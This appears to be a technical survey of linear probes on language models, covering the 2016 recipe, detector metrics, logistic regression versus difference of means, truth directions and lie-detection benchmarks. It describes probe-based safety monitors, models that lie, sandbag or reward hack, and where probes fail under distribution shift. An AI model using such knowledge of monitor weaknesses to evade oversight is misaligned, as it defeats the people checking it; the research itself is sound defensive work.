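# Refinements of Linear Probing Since 2016

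## The 2016 linear probe and how it is applied to language models

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts a property of what the network is processing, such as a word's part of speech or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and leave the network itself unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) set out the standard procedure and tested it on image classifiers. Researchers have since applied the procedure to large language models and changed nearly every step.

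A neural network transforms its input in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set in training and applies a simple nonlinear function. The output is a vector of numbers called the layer's activation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation for every token at every layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of a hundred tokens yields 8,000 vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in one such vector x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant to get the score w·x + b. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far x lies along that direction.

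### Why a linear classifier

A puzzle in information theory led Alain and Bengio to linear classifiers. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so by Shannon's measure, information about the right answer can be lost from layer to layer but never gained. Yet deep networks work better than shallow ones. The paper illustrates the puzzle with a picture of a lion, shown once as an image and once as the hexadecimal code of the file. The code holds at least as much information, but only the image would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

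Alain and Bengio avoided this problem by replacing Shannon's measure with a practical one, how well a linear classifier performs on a given layer's activations. This measure suits image classifiers because their last stage is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to rearrange the data until flat boundaries can separate the classes. A probe at each layer shows how far that rearrangement has progressed. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

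### The procedure

1. Freeze the network. Its weights stay where training left them, and no error signal from the probe flows back into them.
2. Pick a layer k, run every labelled example through the network, and record the activation h_k.
3. Fit the classifier softmax(W h_k + b). The matrix W has one row of weights per class, so W h_k + b is a list of scores, one for each class. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which turns them into probabilities.
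4. Choose W and b to minimize cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct class.
5. Measure the probe's error on examples it did not train on.
6. Repeat with a fresh W and b at every other layer, and plot error against depth.

With two classes, only the difference between the two scores matters, so the softmax reduces to logistic regression, with a single weight vector w and the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h_k + b))). Most work on language models uses this form.

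Step 4 is a convex problem, so any minimum that gradient descent reaches has the lowest possible loss. This mattered to Alain and Bengio because they wanted the probe's error to reflect the layer itself. They write that a probe makes sense only on the assumption that it is the best possible linear classifier for those features, or close to it. Without convexity, training could get stuck at a poor solution, and a high error at layer 10 might reflect that rather than a lack of usable information in the layer. Convexity also means that someone tracking a network through its training can start each new probe from the previous one's weights.

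Step 5 requires held-out data, so researchers usually divide the labelled examples into three sets. They fit the weights on the training set and use the validation set (or development set) to make all other choices, such as which layer to use or when to stop training. They use the test set only at the end, because making choices based on test results makes those results too optimistic. In their experiment on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio kept 10,000 validation examples for early stopping. They stopped training the probe once its validation error stopped improving, even though its training error could have gone lower.

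Size was the other practical problem. An early version of the paper reports that the two authors trained Inception, a large image network, for two to three weeks, saved a copy every hour, and found it "absolutely impossible" to fit some 20 probes to each copy. At one point in Inception v3, an activation has 426,320 numbers. ImageNet, the image collection they used, has 1,000 classes, so a full probe there would need more than 426 million weights. They reduced the number of features either by averaging each image channel over all positions in the picture, which leaves one number per channel, or by keeping 1,000 features picked at random. They acknowledge that random selection favours layers that had few features to begin with. They also saved activations to disk. With ResNet-50, another image network, they could process 6,000 examples a second by reading stored activations, compared with about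 100 by running the network.

The 2016 recipe already included rough forms of pooling and regularization, mostly for the sake of speed. Averaging over positions is a form of pooling. Early stopping and a cap on the number of features are forms of regularization because they keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

### What the first probes found

On ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet pictures into 1,000 classes, a probe after the first block of layers had an error of 0.94, a little better than the 0.999 of random guessing. After the last block, the error was 0.31. Probes on Inception v3 also improved steadily with depth. Alain and Bengio found this regularity striking, though they point out that training requires only the last layer to be linearly separable. The gradual improvement in earlier layers is a side effect.

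The MNIST result shows that a probe can score well even when the network has learned nothing. A linear classifier on the raw pixels had a test error of about 8%. Probes on a small, untrained convolutional network with random weights reduced this to 2%. Most of the drop came at the first ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Random filters followed by a nonlinearity evidently give a linear classifier many useful new features. Random layers do not always help, however. In a toy network with 32 untrained layers of equal width, given data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, probe error rose from zero towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method in language research, describes how later researchers adopted untrained networks as a baseline because probes can score well on them.

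Probes also revealed a fault that the training loss did not. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network, far too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut from the input to layer 64. The network then trained, but the probes showed that the first 63 layers carried no useful signal and that the network relied on the second half.

Other researchers had repeatedly suggested adding hidden layers to the probe. Alain and Bengio called this "premature", chiefly because training such a probe is no longer a convex problem. They called it a "multi-layer probe", a term that today can also mean a linear probe that reads several layers of the model. Later critics added that an expressive probe may learn to compute the property itself instead of detecting it in the activations.

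### From images to text

Other researchers had the same idea as Alain and Bengio. Belinkov traces it in language research to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words. In 2016, a third group applied it to the hidden states of a translation system. Probing of language models grew out of both this research and Alain and Bengio's image experiments, but it differs from the image experiments in two ways that affect almost every later refinement.

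One difference is the token axis. An image network gives one activation per layer for the whole picture. A language model gives a matrix with S rows, one per token, and D columns, one for each number in an activation, so scoring the whole text requires a rule for reducing S rows to one score. The simplest rule is the mean. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) define the linear probe as the average of w·x over all tokens and credit it to Alain and Bengio, who similarly averaged over image positions. For a linear score, averaging the activations and then scoring the result is the same as scoring each token and then averaging the scores. The order matters once the rule involves a maximum or a nonlinear function. Another common rule is to use only the last token, because its activation in a standard language model can draw on the whole text.

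The labels also differ. Belinkov separates the original task, in which the network maps an input to its target y, from the probing task, in which the probe maps an activation to some property z, usually with its own dataset. In the experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, y and z were the same, since the probes predicted the classes that the network was learning to predict. A language model's target is the next token, while the probe's label may be "grammatical" or "dangerous". The property therefore need not become easier to separate towards the last layer, where the activations are used to predict the next token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B after cross-validation, and Kramár and colleagues also use a layer from the middle of the model. Someone must also write or collect the labelled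 examples, and their quality limits what the probe can learn.

### Diagnosing and detecting

Alain and Bengio used the probe to diagnose what happens inside a network, and much research still uses it that way, with almost the same method. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into a model's activations and tests whether the model can identify it. With the model's weights fixed, a nine-way logistic regression predicts the injected sentence from the last prompt token's activations at a later layer. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's own answers separates information present in the activations from information the model can report.

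A detector, by contrast, runs while people use the model and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. It adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to spot conversations with high stakes for the user or others, and estimated that the probes needed about six orders of magnitude less computation than separate language-model monitors. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used linear probes to detect attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons from Anthropic's Claude models. The probes performed as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into its public Gemini service, drawing on the work of Kramár and colleagues. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward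 hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect, in real time, when models cheat to earn a reward. Interest in probes is growing partly because monitors that read only text are becoming less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, where such monitors would miss it.

The two uses call for different standards. In diagnosis, a high score needs further evidence behind it, because it does not show that the network uses the information. Belinkov stresses this point and cites an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a linguistic property never varied, so that it could not help with the task, and probes still recovered the property. This hardly matters for a detector, since a monitor can use even an incidental trace of danger in the activations if the trace is reliable.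 The main risk for a detector is distribution shift, meaning that the texts it is used on differ in kind from the texts it was trained on. McKenzie and colleagues trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six outside datasets, which included medical records and hostile prompts. Kramár and colleagues made all their test sets differ from the training and validation data. A diagnostic probe can often do without such a severe test, because the question it answers may concern only one carefully built dataset.

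### Scoring a detector

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on how common positive examples are, so researchers mostly report two other figures. The first, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The second figure, recall at 1% false positives, is the height of the curve at the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

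A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when few false positives are allowed. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on the test datasets, but at 1% false positives the best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. The area under the ROC curve between 0 and 1% false positives is at most 0.01, so a probe can do badly there and lose almost nothing in AUROC.

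A deployed detector has to work at low false-positive rates. Suppose a service handles a million messages a day and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A probe with 43% recall at 1% false positives would catch 430 of those and flag about 10,000 harmless messages, so roughly one flagged message in 24 would be dangerous. This is tolerable if a flag only sends the message to a more resource-intensive check, but not if it blocks the user. Cunningham and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and recall at any single rate too noisy. They instead measure the area under the ROC curve with false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale, from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the low rates much more weight.

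### What counts as a gain

Moving the recipe to language models turns each of its steps into a choice.

| Choice | 2016 recipe | Alternatives on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Weights that minimize cross-entropy | The difference between the two classes' average activations |
| Regularization | Early stopping, fewer features | A penalty on large weights |
| Layer | A separate probe at every layer | One chosen layer, or several combined |
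| Pooling | Channel averages over image positions | Last token, mean, maximum, or learned weights for each token |
| Nonlinearity | None | Hidden layers or other nonlinear terms in the probe |
| Data | The network's own training labels | Synthetic, hand-labelled or deployment examples of a new property |

A change to any of these is a gain if it beats a well-tuned logistic regression on the same model and data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tunes its probe in a typical way, minimizing the average cross-entropy plus α‖w‖² and choosing α on the development set. Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The layer should be chosen just as carefully. An untuned baseline is easy to beat, and if a new kind of probe is tested on a larger model or with better examples, improvements due to the model or the examples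 will be credited to the probe.

Differences between probes are often small enough that the choice of data or training settings can change which one performs best. McKenzie and colleagues chose the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, because it had the highest AUROC on their development data. On the test data, a simpler rule that weights tokens by their own scores did slightly better. They caution that a more exhaustive search over training settings might reorder the methods. Comparison with a sound baseline can also weaken the case for a more elaborate method. Sparse autoencoders re-express an activation as a short list of active features, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which probes on those features did not consistently outperform simple linear probes.

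## Finding the direction: logistic regression or difference of means

A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b. The constant b shifts the threshold but doesn't change how examples are ranked, so two probes on the same activations rank examples differently only if their w vectors point in different directions. The 2016 method finds the direction by minimizing cross-entropy. Since 2023, many researchers have instead subtracted one class's average activation from the other's, which requires no optimization.

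People use w for detection and for steering, and a direction that works well for one can work badly for the other. Detection requires a direction that separates the classes. Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, requires a direction that the later layers respond to.

### Three estimators

Let μ₊ be the average activation of the positive training examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones.

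- Logistic regression chooses the w and b with the lowest cross-entropy. No formula gives the answer, so an optimizer searches for it.
- Difference of means sets w = δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Many papers call it mass-mean probing.
- The whitened difference of means sets w = Σ⁻¹δ. Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes: subtract from each activation the average of its own class, then measure how each pair of numbers varies together. Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis and trace it to a 1936 paper by R. A. Fisher.

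Whitening multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes its components uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Scoring the whitened activations with their difference of means gives the same results as scoring the original activations with Σ⁻¹δ.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds the whitened direction Σ⁻¹δ, given unlimited data, when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and their means differ by δ. Logistic regression fits a linear function to the log ratio of the class densities at x. When the covariances are equal, the quadratic terms in that log ratio cancel, which leaves δᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant.

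Training sets for large models are often small relative to the size of an activation. An activation of Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, so Σ has about 33.6 million distinct entries, and an estimate of Σ from fewer than 8,192 examples has no inverse. With so few examples, some flat boundary will also almost always separate the training classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the weights of logistic regression then grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of the boundary with the widest margin. A strong penalty on the weights pulls that direction back towards δ. Difference of means avoids these problems because it estimates only two averages.

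### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Within each class, both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The class means differ by δ = (1, 0), so positive examples average one unit higher on the first number and the same on the second.

If the data are Gaussian, the scores w·x are too. Subtract the score of a random negative example from that of a random positive one, and the result has mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. AUROC is the probability that this result is above zero:

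AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

1. For difference of means, w = (1, 0). Then w·δ = 1 and wᵀΣw = 1, so AUROC = Φ(1/√2) = Φ(0.71) = 0.76.
2. For the whitened direction, Σ⁻¹ is 1/0.19 times the matrix with rows (1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1), so Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to (1, −0.9). Again w·δ = 1, but wᵀΣw = 1 + 0.81 − 2(0.9)(0.9) = 0.19. AUROC = Φ(1/√0.38) = Φ(1.62) = 0.95.
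3. Now let the correlation on new data be −0.9 and keep both probes as they are. For the whitened direction wᵀΣw becomes 1 + 0.81 + 1.62 = 3.43, and AUROC falls to Φ(1/√6.86) = Φ(0.38) = 0.65. Difference of means ignores the second number and stays at 0.76.

The second number is useless alone, with an AUROC of 0.5, but it contains most of the noise in the first number. The whitened probe cancels that noise by subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first. When the correlation between the two numbers changes sign, the same subtraction adds noise.

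A milder shift does less harm. The whitened direction still separates the classes better than difference of means as long as the new correlation is above 0.45, where wᵀΣw = 1.81 − 1.8(0.45) = 1. The example also favors difference of means by holding δ, the difference between the class averages, fixed. If δ changes on new data, either probe can fail.

### Classifying true and false statements

Marks and Tegmark made difference of means a standard probe for language models by testing whether it could separate true statements from false ones. They used Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and statements simple enough that the models very likely encoded the relevant facts. One dataset contains statements about which country a city is in, another about what Spanish words mean, and a third about which of two numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine is larger. Other datasets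 negate these statements, reverse the comparison, or join two city statements with "and" or "or". Three datasets with more varied statements came from earlier research. A control set contains text that is neither true nor false and ends in either a likely or an unlikely word.

To find where to read the activations, they ran a model on a prompt asking whether Toronto is in Canada and copied its activations, one at a time, into a run asking the same about Chicago. Copying activations from the end of the statement, including the full stop, shifted the answer towards TRUE, so they trained their probes there, on a middle layer.

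They used the whitened form when the test examples came from the training dataset, and plain difference of means otherwise. The worked example supports this choice, since correlations measured on one dataset may not hold on another.

On the 7-billion model, difference of means transferred to other datasets less accurately than logistic regression. On the two larger models, the methods were about equal, and every method trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements labelled the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Adding the opposites of the training statements and moving to a larger model both improved transfer, and these effects were clearer than that of the choice of method. Probes trained on the control set did worse than chance on some of the negated statements, where false endings tend to be likely, so the other probes were detecting more than how probable the text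 was.

Later benchmarks disagree about which estimator classifies better. *AxBench* (2025), which uses a language model to generate examples for hundreds of concepts, places difference of means among the best detectors. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests image models, finds the highest AUROCs for logistic regression and for linear support vector machines, which like logistic regression look for a separating boundary. Their lead is clearest where concepts often occur together, as in much real-world data, which is also where a probe gains most from correcting for correlated features.

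### Which direction the model uses

Difference of means first appeared in this literature as a way to change a model's outputs. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make the language model LLaMA repeat fewer common misconceptions. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, using 5,918 pairs of questions and answers. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in a "truthful" direction. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

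They tried both the probe's weights and the difference of means as the direction for that shift, and the difference of means worked clearly better. They therefore used logistic regression to choose where to intervene and the difference of means to set the direction.

Marks and Tegmark ran a similar comparison on a different dataset from the one used to find the directions. They added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish translations and measured how far the model moved towards answering TRUE. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as likely to answer TRUE as it is for true statements.

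| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

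The probes had very similar accuracy on these translations, so accuracy did not predict the effect. The gap in effect was large on the 13-billion-parameter model and much smaller on the 70-billion-parameter one. When Marks and Tegmark subtracted the directions to turn true statements false on the larger model, every direction from true/false data scored between 0.89 and 1.03, whichever estimator produced it.

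Part of the gap may come from the length of the added vector. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it gave the average false statement the same probe score as the average true one. The scaled vector is δ itself for difference of means, but for any other direction w, including one found by logistic regression, it is the projection of δ onto w, which gets shorter as w turns away from δ. In the two-number example, the vector along the whitened direction would have length 0.74, compared with 1 for δ.

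Strong effects in such tests do not prove that a probe has found a direction for truth. In the bottom row of the table, difference of means on likely and unlikely text produced strong effects, even though that probe classified truth badly overall. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish translations, so a direction for probability can be mistaken for a direction for truth.

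Nora Belrose gave a theoretical argument for δ on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group. Suppose the model reads some concept from x through a linear function β·x + α, where β is unknown. The available labels may be noisy or describe a slightly different concept. Assume only that the model's function predicts them better than a constant guess would.

Then β·δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the function would on average score positive examples no higher than negative ones, and under any of the usual convex losses, its loss could not be lower than that of the best constant function. Conversely, any β with β·δ > 0 meets the assumption after suitable rescaling. The possible directions of β are therefore all those less than 90° from δ.

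A push along δ raises β·x for every permitted β. A push in any other direction u has a component perpendicular to δ, and some permitted β points strongly enough against that component that the push lowers β·x. In the two-number example with β = (1, 2), pushing along (1, 0) raises the model's reading by 1, while pushing along (1, −0.9) changes it by 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

This makes δ the safest choice in the worst case, though pushing along β would work better if β were known. The argument also assumes a linear readout, but the later layers of a real model are nonlinear. It does not cover classification, and Belrose's post does not explain why difference of means can also read out concepts robustly under distribution shift. Mallen and Belrose (2023) had found this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, using models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob"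 appears in the prompt.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) directly tested whether logistic regression is better for detecting a behaviour and difference of means is better for steering it. They ran both estimators on Llama-3.1-8B for three behaviours and used every direction for both tasks. The claim held for deception and for high-stakes conversations, but the reverse was true for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief. They attribute the reversal partly to the data. In each deception pair, the two texts shared the same factual statement and differed only in a system prompt that called the assistant honest or deceptive, so subtraction cancelled nearly everything else. In the sycophancy pairs, the replies themselves differed.

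A difference-of-means direction that classifies well may have little effect on behaviour. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used such directions to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROCs up to 0.829. They also instructed the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest that the model was in deployment recovered 83%.

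*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require an arbitrary choice of how far to push an activation. It takes two prompts about people born in different decades and replaces one activation's component along a candidate direction with the other's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its predicted decade should change to the other person's. The paper finds that probes trained without regularization tend to pick directions that fail such tests, so at least some of the case against logistic regression applies only to unregularized fits.

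### Truth and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that truth probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements with "not" in them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this failure with two directions, t_G and t_P. t_G points towards truth in every statement, while t_P points towards truth in affirmative statements and towards falsehood in negated ones.

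Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activation is then roughly a common part plus τt_G + τp·t_P. Taking differences of means within each kind of statement gives

δ_affirmative = 2(t_G + t_P) and δ_negated = 2(t_G − t_P).

Their inner product is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), so whether a probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones depends on which vector is longer. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. This fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the truth directions for city statements and for their negations were opposite in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and aligned in later ones.

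Bürger and colleagues built a probe on this plane, which later papers call TTPD or Truth2D. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a version of it:

1. Subtract the average activation from every example.
2. Find a truth direction by least squares, using the true/false labels.
3. Find a polarity direction by logistic regression, using the affirmative/negated labels.
4. Reduce each activation to its two projections on those directions.
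5. Classify the pair of numbers with a weight for each and a constant.

The polarity coordinate lets the probe use a different threshold for negated statements. Least-squares regression on two labels gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, so this version also whitens the data.

Bürger and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.8% on lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios. In an early version of the work, their probe scored 95% and logistic regression scored 79% ± 8 points. The training statements were short and simple, so the scenarios differed considerably from them. A probe that uses two coordinates is much less able to rely on correlations that hold only in the training set than one that uses thousands.

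A simpler remedy is to balance the training set. If it has equal numbers of true and false statements in both affirmative and negated form, the t_P terms cancel in the class averages, and the plain difference of means is 2t_G. Adding negated examples therefore gives most of the benefit of the special probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, particularly under negation, so the problem also shrinks as models improve.

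Polarity is only one of the things that can vary. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models hold many truth directions, some shared by all domains, some specific to one, and others in between. It considers lies about facts and logic, sycophantic lies, and deliberate underperformance on tests. Using two dimensions does not particularly protect a probe against shifts between these types of deception.

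### Lie detection in 2026

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested five probes under such shifts in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models themselves generated. In one dataset, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself. In another, it hides that it knows the user's gender. The other two involve hazardous topics, where the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one.

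Besides logistic regression, difference of means and Truth2D, they tested a polynomial probe, which adds products of pairs of features, and iterative nullspace projection. The last trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, and repeats, to see how much of the signal survives. These are AUROCs on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at a fifth and at two thirds of the model's depth:

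| Probe | Convincing game, one fifth | Convincing game, two thirds | Average of four datasets at both depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Truth2D | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Polynomial | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Difference of means | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Among the structured probes, Moustafa and colleagues see the clearest gains in Truth2D, but its lead of 0.01 over logistic regression is too small to support a preference, especially as they ran no significance tests. All the averages are below chance, so the ranking is of probes that mostly failed. On the convincing game, where probes worked, logistic regression came first at both depths and difference of means came last.

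Where the model denied knowing a hazardous answer, all five probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19, so they reliably ranked honest answers above lies. Changing the estimator barely changed this error. Probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained on examples from the test datasets, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, averaged 0.93. The activations therefore contained some signal that a linear probe could find, but training on the DolusChat examples led the probes away from it.

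Using different training data, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report a better result for difference of means in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had each model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. The roles included characters who deny knowledge they have. They computed this "persona direction" without using labelled lies.

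On Llama-3.3-70B, logistic-regression probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others (transfer AUROC). The persona direction's average transfer AUROC was 0.916. It was also higher than the probes' average on Mistral and Gemma models, by 0.094 and 0.175 respectively. On Qwen2.5-72B it was lower, at 0.453 compared with 0.559, and it remained lower after the researchers got Qwen to stay in role far more often.

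This comparison changes both the estimator and the training data, and other results in the paper suggest that the data matter more. A logistic-regression probe trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions averaged 0.778 over Llama's five datasets, compared with 0.899 for the persona direction. Training the same kind of probe on 3,285 of Llama's own lies and honest answers raised its average by 0.100, which closed most of the gap. Logistic regression trained on the benchmark's other datasets, pooled together, also matched the persona direction when the researchers excluded the dataset in which models deny having hazardous knowledge.

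Performance on that dataset was misleading anyway, because nearly all its lies are denials and the persona direction largely detected the wording of a denial, whether or not the denial was honest. When Al Zami and colleagues kept only answers reading "I do not know the answer", the persona direction scored 0.721, while the top 2.5% of random directions scored at least 0.733.

They built a second difference-of-means direction for this case. It compares 60 questions the model can answer with 60 that nobody can answer, and puts the same scripted denial after each so that the answer's wording cannot separate the two sides. This "knowledge direction" scored 0.793 on the identical answers. It also did well on Mistral, but it only narrowly beat random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma. A logistic-regression probe at the same layer of Llama scored 0.779, well within the margin of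 error. The knowledge direction was useful because of how its examples were designed, since subtraction can only isolate what differs between the two sides.

At a strict threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers in each Llama dataset, the persona direction caught 47% of lies, and the logistic-regression probe trained on instruction pairs caught 32%. Logistic regression did better in an outside competition that used other models, averaging 0.784 over eight datasets against 0.705 for the persona direction.

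Al Zami and colleagues also ran a steering test in which every push had the same length relative to the activation. Adding the persona direction, a difference of means, lowered Llama's disclosure of unfavourable facts from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 means full disclosure in every answer. The logistic-regression direction lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. So difference of means can steer better even without a longer push, though the test had only 27 scenarios and the two directions came from different training data.

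### When to use each estimator

Logistic regression is the better default for a detector when labelled examples are plentiful and resemble the texts the detector will score. It can use correlations between features, as the whitened direction does in the worked example, without estimating and inverting Σ. It needs a penalty and a validation set to avoid fitting correlations that exist only by chance.

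Difference of means is a good choice for a detector when there are very few examples, or when the correlations around the concept are likely to change. It works best on matched pairs, because everything the two sides share cancels out. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) uses a closely related probe for cases with only a few examples of misbehaviour, comparing the angle between an activation and each class average. Difference of means is also the natural first choice for steering, but only an intervention can show whether the model responds to the direction.

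The whitened form suits a narrower case, where there are many more examples than activation dimensions and the test data comes from the same source as the training data. It also makes it easier to build many probes on one layer if different concepts have roughly the same Σ, because Σ can be estimated and inverted once, and each new probe then needs only two averages.

For detection, neither alternative has consistently outperformed a well-tuned logistic regression. Calculating δ as well takes almost no extra compute, so practitioners can try both and choose between them using a validation set that differs from the training data in the way deployment data will.

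## Regularizing and optimizing a linear probe

With few examples, logistic regression needs a penalty to keep its weights from growing without limit. The strength of that penalty and the algorithm that fits the weights can each change a probe's results noticeably, yet many researchers leave both at their defaults.

### Why the weights need a limit

Suppose a linear probe is trained on 100 examples, each an activation of 4,096 numbers, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Each example is labeled +1 or −1, possibly at random. A w that gives every example a score equal to its label must satisfy 100 independent linear equations in 4,096 unknowns, and such a system always has a solution. The probe can therefore reach perfect training accuracy even if the labels have nothing to do with the activations.

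Cross-entropy then has no minimum. When every score equals its label, the loss per example is log(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31. Multiplying w by 5 lowers it to 0.007, multiplying by 10 lowers it to 0.00005, and larger factors lower it further. Alain and Bengio relied on convexity to get the best possible linear classifier for each layer, but convexity only ensures that any local minimum is global, not that a minimum exists.

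In this situation, the direction an optimizer returns depends on when it stops. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent approaches the widest-margin direction only very slowly, so the direction can keep changing long after the training error reaches zero.

The widest margin is a poor target when labels are noisy, as labels such as "deceptive" or "high-stakes" tend to be. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian data on which even the best classifier makes mistakes. As the weights grow, the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity. Larger weights alone would not lower AUROC, because scaling the weights does not change how examples are ranked, but the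 direction of the weights also gets worse. On some problems with few relevant features, any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time needs only polynomially many.

### From difference of means to the widest margin

The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, also called ridge, which adds the squared length of w to the loss:

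J(w, b) = −Σ log(probability given to the correct class) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum runs over the n training examples, and the penalty does not apply to b. The scikit-learn library sets the penalty strength with C = 1/λ, so a small C means a strong penalty. Some papers average the loss instead of summing it, which requires a λ n times smaller for the same effect.

The difference of means appears as λ grows. Let y be 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, let q be the probability that the probe gives to the positive class, and let p be the share of positives. At the minimum, the derivatives of J are zero, so

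Σ(yᵢ − qᵢ) = 0 and λw = Σ(yᵢ − qᵢ)xᵢ.

1. The right-hand sum cannot exceed the total length of the activations, so w shrinks towards zero as λ grows.
2. Every score w·xᵢ + b then approaches b, and every qᵢ approaches the same value. The first condition forces that value to be p.
3. Each of the np positives now contributes (1 − p)xᵢ to the sum, and each of the n(1 − p) negatives contributes −p·xᵢ. The total is np(1 − p)μ₊ − np(1 − p)μ₋.
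4. Dividing by λ gives w ≈ (n·p(1 − p)/λ)·(μ₊ − μ₋).

The factor in front affects only the length of w, so a heavily penalized logistic regression ranks examples almost exactly as the difference of means δ does.

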